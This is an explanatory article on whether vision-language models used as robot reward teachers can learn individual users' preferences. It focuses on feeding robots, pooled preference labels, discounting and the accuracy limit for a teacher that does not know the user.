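# Can vision-language models teach robots what a particular person wants?

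## What is a vision-language teacher, and what is a personal preference about a robot?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and produces text. Robotics researchers have begun to use VLMs in place of human teachers to score or compare robot behaviour, and a VLM used this way is a vision-language teacher. For example, a VLM is given pictures of two attempts at a chore and a sentence describing the chore, and it picks the better attempt. The robot learns from many such choices. A generic teacher is a vision-language teacher whose prompt describes the task but not the person the robot serves.

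A robot can complete a task in a way its user dislikes. For example, a robot arm that feeds a person who cannot lift a fork may bring every bite to the mouth without a spill, but move too fast, hover in front of the face, or interrupt the conversation each time it moves. A motion that suits one user may also annoy another.

### Training a robot from comparisons

In reinforcement learning, a robot tries out behaviour, a reward function scores that behaviour, and the robot adjusts its policy (the rule that leads from what it senses to what it does) to collect more reward. Specifying the reward function is hard. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. An engineer would have to define a well-scrambled egg in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a rough definition often yields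 a robot that scores highly without doing what anyone wanted. People can demonstrate the task instead, but they struggle to do this for a machine with many joints and a body unlike their own.

Recognising good behaviour is easier than specifying or performing it, so Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips of robots. Each clip lasted one to two seconds and came from a trajectory, the record of one robot attempt as states and actions or as video. A person watched two clips and picked the better one, called it a tie, or said the two couldn't be compared. This judgment is called a preference label. A neural network, the reward model, learned to give scores that agreed with the labels, while the robot trained to maximise those scores. The person then compared clips of the robot's new behaviour, and the process repeated.

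The step from labels to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the total reward that the model assigns to clip A, and r(B) for clip B. Then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose that in clip A the feeding arm approaches slowly from the side, in clip B it approaches quickly and straight on, and the reward model currently scores them 2 and 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that the person will choose A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction, because only the difference counts. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picks A, the penalty is 0.31. If the person picks B, it is 1.31, and training raises B's score and lowers A's. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the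 Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because raters sometimes make mistakes even when the better clip is obvious.

The method's weakness is that the reward model needs a great many labels, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information about what the person wants, as *Masked IRL* (2025) points out. The contractors in the 2017 experiments compared several hundred to several thousand pairs per task, at three to five seconds a pair, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Later work uses similar numbers. *PrefCLM* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) followed earlier studies in allowing 600 comparisons for teaching a simulated figure to walk and 5,000 for teaching a simulated arm to open a drawer. At four seconds each, 5,000 comparisons take a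 person about five and a half hours. A laboratory can do that once, but a household would have to repeat it for every person and every chore if the goal is to learn what each person likes.

### Putting a model in the teacher's place

*RL-VLM-F* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) keeps the loop above, including the Bradley-Terry formula, but uses a VLM instead of a person to make the comparisons. The method picks two of the robot's camera images at random and gives them to the VLM with a one-sentence goal. The VLM first describes how well each image meets the goal. It then receives that description in a second prompt and labels the pair 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if it sees no difference. The method discards the −1 cases and fits the reward model to the rest. It used the same prompt template for all seven simulated tasks, including opening a drawer, folding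 a cloth and passing a glass of water, so a person had to write only the goal for each new task.

The idea spread quickly. *CoRe* (2026) cites the cost of human labels as the motive for a line of work in which language models and VLMs produce the labels instead. Some researchers still keep a human for the harder cases. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) uses a lighter model, which only measures how well images match a text, to label the easy pairs. The method sends the uncertain pairs to an "oracle", a source of labels treated as correct. This cut oracle queries by up to 80%. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) had the VLM rate single attempts rather than compare two. It did better than the rival methods on six of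 seven simulated tasks and concluded that VLMs can effectively replace people who give feedback. But it measured success rate on those tasks, and a VLM that can judge whether a drawer is open may still be poor at judging whether the arm frightened anyone while opening it.

### Task and style

Robot learning has a fairly settled way of separating a task from a preference about how to do it. *TacStyle* (Robledo, Torres Galaz and colleagues, 2026), a study of robots that adjust how hard they press, defines a task as what the robot should do and a style as how it should do it, depending on the user's preferences. If the task is pushing a door, the style is how slowly or forcefully the robot pushes. In another of the paper's examples, some passengers in a self-driving car feel comfortable when it stays in the slow lane and others want it to save them time, but the task of getting them to their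 destination is the same.

*LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, sorts preferences by the part of the task they constrain. Suppose a robot is told to put a mug on the table. A motion preference limits its path, for instance by keeping the mug and the gripper away from one area of the table. A skill preference changes how the robot performs one step, such as setting the mug down with its handle outward. A user profile is background knowledge that determines which object or place the robot should choose, such as a coaster for a user who likes to protect table surfaces. The mug ends up on the table in all three cases, because the paper defines a preference as selecting among the trajectories that complete the task, never as replacing the goal. The benchmark therefore scores preference satisfaction, or whether the robot acted as the user wished,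 separately from task success. Current robot policies had trouble following preferences on the benchmark without extra training.

For a feeding arm, task success means getting food from the plate into the mouth. People's preferences beyond that are unusually well documented because several groups have interviewed potential users. For *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) talked to 21 people who need help with eating, then put a feeding robot in the homes of two of them, both co-authors of the study, for three meals each. The robot took requests in ordinary language, and the log of those requests is a good record of how the two wanted to be fed.

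Speed is the simplest preference. One of the two users told the robot to go faster between bites of apple. Speed here includes pace, meaning when the next bite comes, which a single number can't specify. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to start a bite when chewing subsides and to wait while it continues. One participant liked it because it matched their own pace, whereas a robot on a fixed 45-second timer did not adjust to it.

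A preference for caution is a wish for checks and margins. One person's preference can change from meal to meal. The user who wanted the apple faster also had the robot skip its confirmation step while he ate alone, then asked it to confirm before each transfer when he ate in company. The robot also doesn't have to follow every preference. When an occupational therapist testing the system asked for the mouth wipe to stop 3 centimetres from the face, the system rejected the request because it was outside its safety limits.

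Comfort concerns the body and the space around it. *Balancing Efficiency and Comfort in Robot-Assisted Bite Transfer* (Belkhale, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) expresses it as a formula. The formula penalises the robot when any part of the arm or food is outside a cone that opens outward from the mouth and tilts downward, away from the line of sight. The penalty is steeper above the mouth than below. A separate term rewards efficiency, measured as the share of the food inside the mouth at the end of the movement. The two goals conflict, since the path that delivers most of a carrot may bring the arm close to the face. Users clearly preferred a robot that balanced the two to one that maximised comfort alone.

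How a robot should move depends partly on whether the person is eating with others. The other home user of FEAST had the arm retract after every bite to see the person opposite, and told it to be quiet. In *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service*, Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira (2026) had six people with disabilities design their ideal restaurant meal with a robot. They concluded that the robot should act like an attentive waiter, whose help is unobtrusive and fits the situation at the table. This is social tact, which engineers have addressed least. Jenamani and colleagues checked three feeding systems, including their own, against 46 requirements from their interviews, and none explicitly addressed whether the robot's motion looks acceptable in company.

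The last kind of preference is a household convention, an arbitrary rule of one home. Suppose the arm also handles the mug, and in this house the mug goes back to the left of the plate because it always has. A visitor couldn't work this out from principles of comfort or manners and would have to see it done or ask.

Most of these wishes fit the scheme of Li and colleagues. Speed and distance are motion preferences, spearing food to suit a narrow mouth opening is a skill preference, and where the mug goes is the sort of choice a user profile determines. Tact fits badly because the right moment for a bite depends on who is talking, and the benchmark includes only preferences that someone can express in language and a program can check.

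### Shared norms and individual preferences

A shared norm is a preference about robot behaviour that nearly everyone in a population holds. An individual preference is one person's stable wish about robot behaviour, on which other people differ. The distinction matters a lot when the teacher has no prior data on the user.

In *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts*, Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues (2023) showed ten people with motor impairments videos of a feeding robot and asked where its arm should rest. They found both a shared norm and personal preferences. Participants did not want the arm to wait in front of the face before delivering a bite, because it would come between them and their company. Even those who can only take food from the front agreed. This norm was shared at least among these ten, but it was not obvious to engineers, since several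 existing feeding robots waited in exactly that position. Participants disagreed about where the arm should rest between bites. One wanted it above the plate, since it has to return there anyway, another wanted it lowered out of the line of sight, and a third wanted to switch between the two depending on whether he was in a hurry. Preferences about pace also differed. Some insisted on controlling it, while the member of the research team who is himself paralysed from the neck down was willing to leave it to the robot, as he already does with caregivers.

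The Bradley-Terry formula can't represent this second kind of wish, because it has a single reward r that doesn't depend on the user. If seven users in ten choose the raised arm and three the lowered one, and their labels are pooled, the best fit gives the raised arm a reward higher by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The robot maximises reward, so it raises the arm for all ten. The other three users' choices count only as noise, much like raters' mistakes. *StARS* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on socially appropriate robots, much of which averages human ratings into one notion of "appropriate" and so hides real disagreement.

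### Two claims in dispute

The first claim is that generic teachers capture only task success. Much about how researchers build these teachers supports it. RL-VLM-F prompts the VLM to pick the image that better achieves the goal, but a still image of a fork halfway to the mouth doesn't show how fast the fork is moving. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of VLMs that rank several attempts at once, selected tasks whose completion is visible in the scene and made the robot transparent during training, partly to keep the VLM's attention on completion. A VLM that can't see the arm can't judge the path it took. In *PrefCLM*, Wang and colleagues argue more generally that a teacher which receives only images, without the robot's actions, may miss smoothness and intent. These limits come from the set-ups, so the claim could be true of the teachers researchers have built without being true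 of the models inside them. A VLM has learned from a vast amount of human images and text, and it may well answer that nobody likes a fork in front of the face if someone shows it the arm and asks. The claim is also much more plausible for individual preferences than for shared norms.

The second claim is that a user description fixes the fault. A user description is text in the prompt that says what the user wants or who the user is. A persona prompt is a user description that gives traits or a character and leaves the model to infer the preferences. The PrefCLM study stated preferences directly, adding sentences such as a wish that the robot move "slowly and cautiously when feeding me". Ten students and university staff then tried a real feeding arm, and rated the versions trained this way as more satisfying than one trained without their input. This result is encouraging but not conclusive.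 The teachers in that study were language models that wrote scoring programs and saw no images. The participants had also commented on the robot's behaviour three times during training, so the higher ratings cannot be attributed to the opening description alone.

The rounds of comments are there because people rarely state their wishes completely at the first attempt. Some wishes about the feeding arm are easy to put in a prompt, such as "keep the arm low between bites". But one participant in interviews by Nanavati and colleagues described telling a caregiver "not that much" and then "little more" during a meal, which takes up all the conversation.

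## What do today's vision-language teachers reward?

One way to check whether generic teachers capture only task success is to read the prompts researchers give them. A teacher's label can depend only on the images it receives, its prompt and its training. Papers in this field usually describe these in enough detail to show where a preference about style could affect the label.

### How RL-VLM-F labels a pair of images

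Later researchers have adapted the prompt from RL-VLM-F (2024) and used the method as a baseline. Its VLM compares two camera images, first in words and then with a label. For the drawer task, the first prompt contains questions about what each image shows and whether the two differ in how well they achieve the goal, "to open the drawer". The second prompt contains the same questions, the VLM's answer and a new question, "Is the goal better achieved in Image 1 or Image 2?" The VLM replies −1 if it is unsure or finds no difference, and RL-VLM-F then leaves the pair out of training.

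The VLM labels 40 pairs after every 4,000 steps of the robot's practice, up to 20,000 pairs in total. After each round, the program updates the reward model and rescores the robot's stored experience with it.

Only the goal text changes from task to task, so a preference about style would have to appear there. Six of the seven goals name only a result, such as a straight rope or a ball in the goal. The seventh, moving a glass of water to a target "without causing too many water droplets to spill", also limits how the robot moves.

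The rest of the set-up further narrows what the VLM judges. The second prompt contains no images, so a difference in how the robot moves can't affect the label unless the VLM mentions it in its first answer. In the three tabletop tasks, Wang and colleagues also made the robot transparent so that the VLM would focus on the object. Pictures of a closed drawer therefore look the same whether the arm is lunging at the handle or easing towards it.

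The best pair of images for teaching style would show equal progress achieved in different ways. But when Wang and colleagues checked the labels against the simulator's own reward, they found that errors and "no difference" answers became more common as the two images got closer in progress. Because the method drops "no difference" pairs, it is most likely to discard or mislabel the pairs that could teach style.

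Asking a VLM only about the goal can also be an advantage. A robot learning to sweep a cube into a hole did better with the VLM's labels than with labels computed from the benchmark's hand-written reward. Wang and colleagues suspect that the hand-written reward was at fault because it included a bonus for grasping the cube, which the robot doesn't need to do to push it. If so, the VLM's labels helped by leaving out an engineer's arbitrary preference about how to do the task.

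### What later systems judge

Some later systems also question a general-purpose VLM but show it more of the motion. In *Policy Learning from Large Vision-Language Model Feedback Without Reward Modeling*, Luu, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe PLARE, which gives the VLM the first, middle and last frames of each of two recorded clips. The VLM picks the clip that better performs the task described in the text. PLARE then trains the robot directly, without a reward model, to make the actions in the preferred clip more likely. It averaged 70% success on four simulated tasks, compared with 62% for RL-VLM-F and 78% for training on oracle labels. Three frames can show how far an arm travelled but can easily miss a jolt or a moment of hard contact.

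*CoRe* has "preference-aligned" in its title, and its main example is about how a robot does a task. A robot rewarded only for driving in a nail may learn to hit it with the hammer's handle. CoRe has a language model write several candidate reward programs and keeps the one that agrees best with a VLM's labels of video pairs. A second reward, learned from the same labels, covers what the program misses. The robot hammered successfully in 98% of trials, compared with 33% for a method that selects reward programs by task completion.

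But hardly anyone wants a robot to hammer with the handle, so this is at most a shared norm. The VLM receives a task description, pictures of the start and goal, and the two videos, but no information about the user. The paper also measures label quality by task completion. On average, the VLM chose the clip with more of the task done for 51.5% of the video labels, was wrong by that standard for 15.0%, and gave no preference for 33.5%. Choosing a gentler but less complete attempt would count as wrong.

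Other researchers train a dedicated judge. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, built theirs on CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text. It outputs a score rather than an answer in words. No person labelled the training videos, because the labels followed from how the videos were made:

- For videos of the same task, an expert attempt beats a half-finished one, and a half-finished one beats random motion.
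- If the instruction belongs to a different task from both videos, the videos count as equal.
- If only one video matches the instruction, that video wins, even if it shows random motion and the other shows an expert.

The instructions use different verbs and nouns but describe the same tasks. The expert videos of each task come from one scripted controller with random noise added, so they contain no consistent differences in style for the judge to learn.

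In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to score a whole video from 1 to 5. A 1 means no change relevant to the goal, and a 2 means a small but insufficient change. A 3 means good progress that misses a major requirement or more than one requirement. A 4 means one minor requirement is missing, and a 5 means the final state meets every requirement. The rubric used to create training examples includes the instruction to "judge only the final state without time limits". Successful demonstrations from the main source of videos all received a 5, regardless of how the robot moved. The checking prompt does include one distinction about how the robot acts, between sliding an object and picking it up, which applies if the task description depends on the difference.

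RoboReward's larger model was off by 0.67 points on average on a benchmark of 2,831 videos. The best general-purpose model tested, GPT-5 mini from 2025, was off by 0.69. Lee and colleagues then used the larger RoboReward model to train a real arm to open a drawer, and success rose from 10% to 80%. It rose to 90% when a person gave the rewards instead. That person gave 1 for success and 0 for anything else, so even the human teacher could not express a preference about style.

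*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model on progress labels, success labels and comparisons between videos. The progress label for frame t of a successful video with T frames is t/T, so the halfway frame gets 0.5 whether the robot was fast or slow. The success label is 1 for the last frame and 0 for the others. For the comparisons, the model learns which of two videos better satisfies an instruction. Each pair contrasts a success with a failure, a more complete attempt with a less complete one, the right task with the wrong one, or a normal video with one that partly runs backwards. No pair contains two complete successes at the same task, so the comparisons don't show which of two good ways to do a task someone might prefer.

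Robometer's scores help robots complete tasks. In one experiment, they raised a real robot arm's success rate from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% for a RoboReward model. The robot also learned to avoid collisions that its original policy had caused. Training for success can therefore correct unwanted behavior when that behavior interferes with the task.

| System | What the judge receives | What it judges | Terms for style |
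|---|---|---|---|
| RL-VLM-F, Wang and colleagues | Goal text, two images | Which image better achieves the goal | Spilling, in one of seven goals |
| PLARE, Luu and colleagues | Task text, three frames from each of two clips | Which sequence better performs the task | None |
| *CoRe* | Task text, start and goal images, two videos | Which video is better for the task | Spilling, in one of ten task texts |
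| VLP, Liu and colleagues | Instruction, videos | Which video shows more of the right task | None |
| RoboReward, Lee and colleagues | Task text, one video | How far the final state meets the requirements, from 1 to 5 | Sliding or lifting, if the task text depends on it |
| Robometer, Liang and colleagues | Instruction, one or two videos | Progress, success, and which video better satisfies the instruction | None |

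None of the six receives a description of the user, and the wider field looks similar. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) surveyed models that estimate how far a robot has got with a task, and found that most take their goal from a sentence. They note that human labellers can capture things such as acceptable contact and "implicit behavioral preferences". The four limitations they list for current models are coarse estimates, the assumption that progress rises steadily, slow computation and weak memory, none of which is about individual users.

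The assumption of steady progress does affect how a model scores style. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model has to distinguish slow but useful behaviour from behaviour that achieves nothing. A feeding arm should wait for someone to finish chewing, but a model that assumes steady progress may score the wait as a stall.

### Why rewarding success can reward hurry

It would be natural to think that a teacher who judges only success leaves style open. Often it doesn't, because of how reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. The robot learns to maximise its return,

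R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. It makes a later reward count for less. If the robot receives a single reward of 1 when it succeeds at step T, and nothing before that, its return is γ raised to the power T.

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the value used in CoRe, success is worth 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605, after 50 steps and 0.366 after 100. If a feeding arm can deliver a bite in either time, the quick delivery earns about 65% more, although the teacher would label both a success. The robot therefore learns to hurry, even if the user wants a slow approach and nobody chose to reward speed.

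The discount can even outweigh reliability. Suppose the slow delivery always works, the quick one sometimes fails, and a failure gets no reward and ends the attempt. The quick delivery has the higher expected return if its chance of success is above 0.366/0.605, or 0.605. A robot that maximised this return would choose the quick delivery, which saves 50 steps, even if it failed up to 39% of the time. A penalty for dropping food would change the calculation, but a teacher that only reports success doesn't provide one.

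The pressure to finish quickly depends on the robot receiving its reward at the moment of success. If the teacher instead scores every attempt at step 100, both deliveries have a return of 0.366 and the pressure disappears. It also disappears if γ is exactly 1 or if the controller fixes the arm's speed. At γ = 0.999, which Lee and colleagues used for one simulated task, taking 100 steps instead of 50 reduces the return by only about 5%. For their real arm they used 0.97. At that value, if an attempt ends on success, finishing in 30 steps gives a return of 0.40 and finishing in 60 gives 0.16. The training algorithm can therefore favor faster attempts even though the rubric rules out time limits.

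A reward can favor speed even without discounting. RL-VLM-F's reward model scores every image, so an open drawer earns a high score at each step until the episode ends. In a fixed-length episode, a robot that opens the drawer early collects more of those high scores. PLARE and CoRe compare clips of equal length, so if two clips start from the same position, the faster robot will have made more progress by the end.

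Some rewards instead encourage delay. If a robot earns its current progress score at every step and the episode ends when it succeeds, it would learn to wait just short of the goal. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, hovering at a progress of 0.9 for 100 steps earns about 57, while finishing immediately earns 1. Designers can prevent this by adding a large bonus for success or by rewarding only increases in progress.

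Engineers generally choose the discount factor γ to make learning work, not to match how fast anyone wants the robot to move. In one set of experiments, Liang and colleagues tried 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 and kept whichever trained the best policy. For Robometer that was 0.90, since frequent progress scores make distant rewards less important.

Success-only rewards are more neutral about style when it doesn't affect time or the chance of success. If a path close to the face and a path from the side take equally long and succeed equally often, they earn the same return. The robot's choice between them then depends on chance and on how it moved before training. In the drawer experiment, Lee and colleagues started from a policy trained on demonstrations, so the demonstrators probably influenced the arm's style a good deal.

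### Is the limit in the question or in the teacher?

These systems accept any wording for the task text, so someone could write "open the drawer without slamming it" into RL-VLM-F today. The water task is a small demonstration that this can work. Its goal mentioned spilling, and the trained robot moved the glass to its target without spilling any water. The first claim is therefore weaker than it looks. Because the six systems' prompts include so little about style, we can learn little from their results about how well a VLM would judge style if prompted to. Researchers have tested that separately, with videos of undesirable behaviour and with preferences stated in the prompt.

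But better wording helps only if the images contain the evidence. Spilled water is still visible in the next picture, but a slammed drawer and a gently opened one may look identical a second later. A request about slamming would fail in RL-VLM-F even with a perfect VLM, unless someone replaced the single images with video. The transparent arm is an easier problem, since an engineer can make it visible again.

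Rewording the instruction works less well for the purpose-trained judges. Liang and colleagues cut every video to eight frames so that Robometer can't use length as a sign of quality. At a steady speed, a drawer that takes 5 seconds to open and one that takes 20 give nearly the same eight frames, so the model can't tell whether the robot followed an instruction to open it "slowly". RoboReward's input doesn't have this restriction, but its training examples reward the final state, so they give the model little basis for learning how a word like "gently" should affect a score.

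New training data could change this, and RoboReward already has a suitable technique for producing it. Lee and colleagues needed examples of failure but had mostly successful videos, so they kept each video and changed the instruction. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as a success if that was the instruction, but only as partial progress if the instruction was to put the pepper on the shelf. The same method could pair a video of a fast pour with an instruction to pour slowly, and give the pair a low score. The present pipeline rules out such examples because its planning prompt also includes instructions to judge only the final state and ignore time limits.

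## How much do people differ, and what limit does that set for a teacher who does not know the user?

A vision-language teacher that could judge the speed of every pour would still need to know which speed its user wants. It could learn one speed and apply it in every home if everyone wanted the same one, but if people differ, a generic teacher will suit some users and annoy others.

### Movement and distance

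Personalising a robot would be easy if each person had the same taste in movement for every chore. Hertel, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) used a robot arm to test whether people's preferences carry over between tasks. Participants demonstrated a household task, such as putting a dish in a dishwasher. The robot then reproduced the motion in versions that balanced several objectives differently, and over repeated interactions it estimated which balance the person liked best. When the person moved on to another task, such as closing the dishwasher, the robot tried to reuse that estimate. A preliminary study gave ten people a few fixed options, and the main study let 20 people explore the options freely.

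According to *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, ELSP's news release on a study by Hertel and colleagues, preferences varied both between users and between tasks, so assuming one taste per person is too simple. The smoothness that people wanted, for example, differed significantly from task to task. But participants tended to want motion that was smooth, and much smoother than their own demonstrations, so a robot that copied its user's movements would get the style wrong. The study covered only short tasks with a robot arm, and its 20 participants are too few to show how common each preference is.

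In *The Influence of Subjects’ Personality Traits on Personal Spatial Zones*, Walters, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2005) asked 28 staff and students at the University of Hertfordshire to walk as close to a 1.1-metre-tall robot as they felt comfortable. 11% came closer than 0.15 metres, 29% stopped between 0.15 and 0.45 metres, 39% between 0.45 and 1.2 metres, and 21% further away. These bands come from research on distances between people, where 0.45 to 1.2 metres is normal for friends in conversation. A robot that always chose this band would match 39% of the participants. When the robot drove towards the participants instead, 38% let it approach until its safety system stopped it half a metre away.

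Some of the variation depends on a person's experience, personality and attitudes to robots. In an experiment with 30 people, Takayama and Pantofaru (2009, *Influences on proxemic behaviors in human-robot interaction*) found that those who had experience with robots or pets needed less space around a robot. Agreeable people came closer when they approached the robot, while neurotic people and those with negative attitudes to robots wanted more room when it approached them. *The influence of robot descriptions and distraction on proxemics* also links negative attitudes to greater distances.

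Takayama and Pantofaru found that when the robot's head pointed at the person's face rather than the legs, women wanted more distance and men wanted less. This would be especially easy for a generic teacher to miss, because if a reward model learned from everyone's labels together, the two effects could cancel and the direction of the head would seem not to matter.

People agree on some things about distance. In *Determining Shape and Size of Personal Space of a Human*, robots passed people on different sides and at different distances. People were more comfortable when the robot passed farther away, and less comfortable when it passed behind them than in front, especially if it was humanoid. A teacher could start with both findings in any home, but people disagree about how close is too close.

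### Feeding

*SPARCS* (Madan, Jenamani and colleagues, 2022) studied the order in which people eat the foods in a meal. The meal was three bites each of banana, kiwi, grape and carrot, which can be eaten in 369,600 orders. Fourteen participants rated how much they liked each food and said whether they save their favourite for last, eat it first or mix. They then recorded their order for six meals, and the researchers tried to predict the seventh.

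One model used only the person's ratings and stated habit. A second model also learned from the person's six recorded meals. The second model predicted the person's choices significantly better than the first and better than random picks, and participants rated its orders as more satisfying. So their meals followed patterns that their stated tastes did not capture. This is weaker evidence that people differ from one another, because the study didn't include a model that had learned from other people's meals. If everyone ate in much the same order, such a model would have done just as well.

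Differences in how to deliver the food are plainer. Madan and colleagues describe two people with spinal cord injuries, whom they call Natalia and Jose. Natalia opens her mouth when she wants a bite, then leans forward and takes the food off the fork. Jose turns towards the robot to ask for a bite, opens their mouth to consent, and wants the food a third of the way inside. A third person, Morgan, has limited movement in his tongue and needs solid food placed next to his lower left molar. Much of this variation comes from people's physical abilities rather than their preferences. This makes it a more serious problem for a teacher that doesn't know the user, because Morgan may be unable to eat food delivered in the most common way.

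Natalia's wishes also depend on the occasion. When she watches television, she wants to move her neck as little as possible. When she eats with friends, she wants the robot to bring the food to a fixed position on her right so it doesn't distract anyone.

The bite-timing system *WAFFLE* lets users set how assertive the robot is. It predicts how many seconds remain until the person wants the next bite. The arm moves forward if the prediction is at or below a threshold and otherwise stops, so a higher threshold makes the robot more assertive. Users choose from five levels, with thresholds from 4 to 8 seconds.

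The researchers tested these thresholds on recordings of six people who had controlled the arm themselves with a button. With a threshold of 6 seconds for everyone, the system's decisions to move or stop matched theirs 66.8% of the time. With the best threshold for each person, the figure was 70.0%. This gain of 3 points is small, and it is slightly overstated because the researchers chose each person's best threshold using the same recordings they tested it on.

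The two people who used WAFFLE at home chose opposite ends of its scale. One used level 1, the cautious end, throughout and the other used level 5, the assertive end, and both enjoyed their meals. The person at level 1 never tried the other levels, so we know that a cautious robot suited him but not whether an assertive one would have bothered him.

### The user-blind limit

Differences like these put a ceiling on how often a generic teacher can be right. Write r(u, q, y) for the reward that user u gets from option y in situation q, and split it into two parts:

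r(u, q, y) = s(q, y) + d(u, q, y)

The shared part, s, is the average over all users. The individual part, d, is how far user u departs from that average, so it averages zero across the population. When the arm waits in front of the face, s is so low that hardly anyone's d makes up for it, so not having it wait there is a shared norm. For the arm's resting place between bites, s differs little between the options, so people's choices depend mostly on d and vary from person to person.

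A generic teacher can learn s from other people, but it has no information about d. To see what this costs, let p(y|q) be the share of users who prefer option y in situation q, and let t(y|q) be the probability that the teacher picks y. Since the teacher picks without knowing the user, the chance that it agrees with a randomly chosen user is

t(y₁|q) × p(y₁|q) + t(y₂|q) × p(y₂|q) + …

with one term for each option. This is a weighted average of the shares, and a weighted average can't be higher than the largest number in it. The teacher therefore does best if it always picks the most popular option, and it then agrees with a share max p(y|q) of users. Its best possible score over many situations is

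average over q of max p(y|q)

The user-blind limit is the highest share of people's choices that a teacher can match if it treats all users in the same situation the same way. This limit can be low. In the benchmark InterSocialBench, the best single answer for each scene matched only 49.1% of people's choices. The limit doesn't depend on how intelligent the teacher is, so it applies to a human stranger as much as to a VLM.

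Suppose six of a feeding robot's ten users want it slow and four want it fast. A teacher that always prefers the slow video agrees with 60% of them, and no teacher that does not know the user can do better. A teacher that tried to be fair by choosing slow 60% of the time and fast 40% of the time would agree with users only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time.

More labels do not raise the 60% limit. If a large population is split in the same way, 100 labels give an estimate of the share who prefer the slow option with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and 10,000 labels reduce that to about half a point. The extra labels make it more certain that most people prefer slow, but they don't show whether a particular user does.

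As with the raised and lowered arm, a Bradley-Terry fit to pooled labels makes the robot choose the more popular option every time, so here it always moves slowly. If the model predicts slow with probability P, its average penalty is −0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P), which is smallest when P is 0.6, so the reward gap is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.405. A 51–49 split would give a gap of 0.04 and a 99–1 split a gap of 4.6, but the robot would behave the same way in both cases. Some training methods add randomness to the robot's choices, so it would sometimes move fast, but regardless of who is eating.

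Researchers can easily miss the problem if they test a teacher against the majority's answer. In the feeding example, "always slow" scores 100% on such a test and still displeases four users in ten. The votes in *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of preferences about graphic design, give a real example. Five raters judged each pair of designs. They were unanimous on 17.3% of pairs, split four to one on 36.1%, and split three to two on 46.6%. A judge that found the majority's choice every time would agree with

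1 × 0.173 + 0.8 × 0.361 + 0.6 × 0.466 = 0.741

of the individual votes, so it would be wrong about one vote in four despite a perfect score against the majority.

A high average score can also hide situations where people disagree. Suppose a test has 100 situations. In each of 70, 98% of people make the same choice, and in each of the other 30, people split 60–40. A teacher that does not know the user can then score at most 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 86.6%, on average. A teacher that scores 86% is close to that limit, but most of its errors are in the situations where the user's own wishes matter most.

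### Who bears the errors

In the feeding example, a score of 60% means that six people always get the speed they want and four never do. Over a whole day of chores, how often each person gets what they want depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time.

The results of Hertel and colleagues suggest that preferences vary by task as well as by user, at least for motion. This spreads the robot's errors more evenly across people, but gives it more to learn about each person. If a wish for speed carried over to every task instead, the same four people would be unhappy with everything the robot did, but a single correction from each of them would fix all the tasks. Suppose a robot faces ten independent choices and 60% of people are in the majority on each. If it always picked the most popular option, it would completely suit only 0.6¹⁰ of users, or about one in 165.

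Agreement with users' choices also doesn't fully measure how well the robot serves them, because it ignores how much they care. The six people who want a slow arm might barely notice a faster one, while the other four might find the slow one unbearable. "Always fast" might then do more good overall, though fewer people would choose it.

Collecting more comparisons may not recover such information. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that very different mixes of users can produce the same pairwise labels. Suppose the feeding arm can rest above the plate, beside it or below the table. In one population, half the users rank these as above, beside, below, and the other half rank them in reverse. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50, and "beside" is everyone's second choice, so it would be a sensible compromise. In another population, half rank them as beside, above,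 below, and the other half in reverse. Every comparison still splits 50–50, but the compromise is now "above". If the labels are anonymous, no number of them will distinguish the two populations.

### When a generic teacher can do better

The more people agree, the higher the limit for a teacher who does not know the user. If 98% of users don't want a robot to pass close behind them, a generic teacher can be right for 98% of them. This limit would still allow a good VLM to judge shared norms almost perfectly.

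The limit also rises if the scene contains clues to what the user wants. In the feeding example, suppose five of the ten people are eating in company and all five want the robot slow. Of the five eating alone, one wants it slow and four want it fast. The limit is still 60% if the teacher can't see whether the user has company. If it can, it chooses slow for those in company and fast for those alone, which raises the limit to 90%. Extra information about the situation can never lower the limit, because the teacher could ignore it.

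The timing of bites is a good example because people show when they are ready. In *Human-Robot Commensality*, Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022) recorded 30 groups of three people eating together. They trained a network to predict whether a diner was about to take a bite, using six-second stretches of data on gaze, speech, posture and the time since the last bite. The network had no record of the diners' preferences, but it was right 82% of the time for groups left out of training. Always predicting a bite would have been right 72% of the time.

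The most useful information was the diner's own eating rhythm, measured by the number of bites so far and the time since the last one. Accuracy fell to 78.1% without it, but only to 81.6% without information about who was speaking. A teacher that receives still images would miss most of that rhythm.

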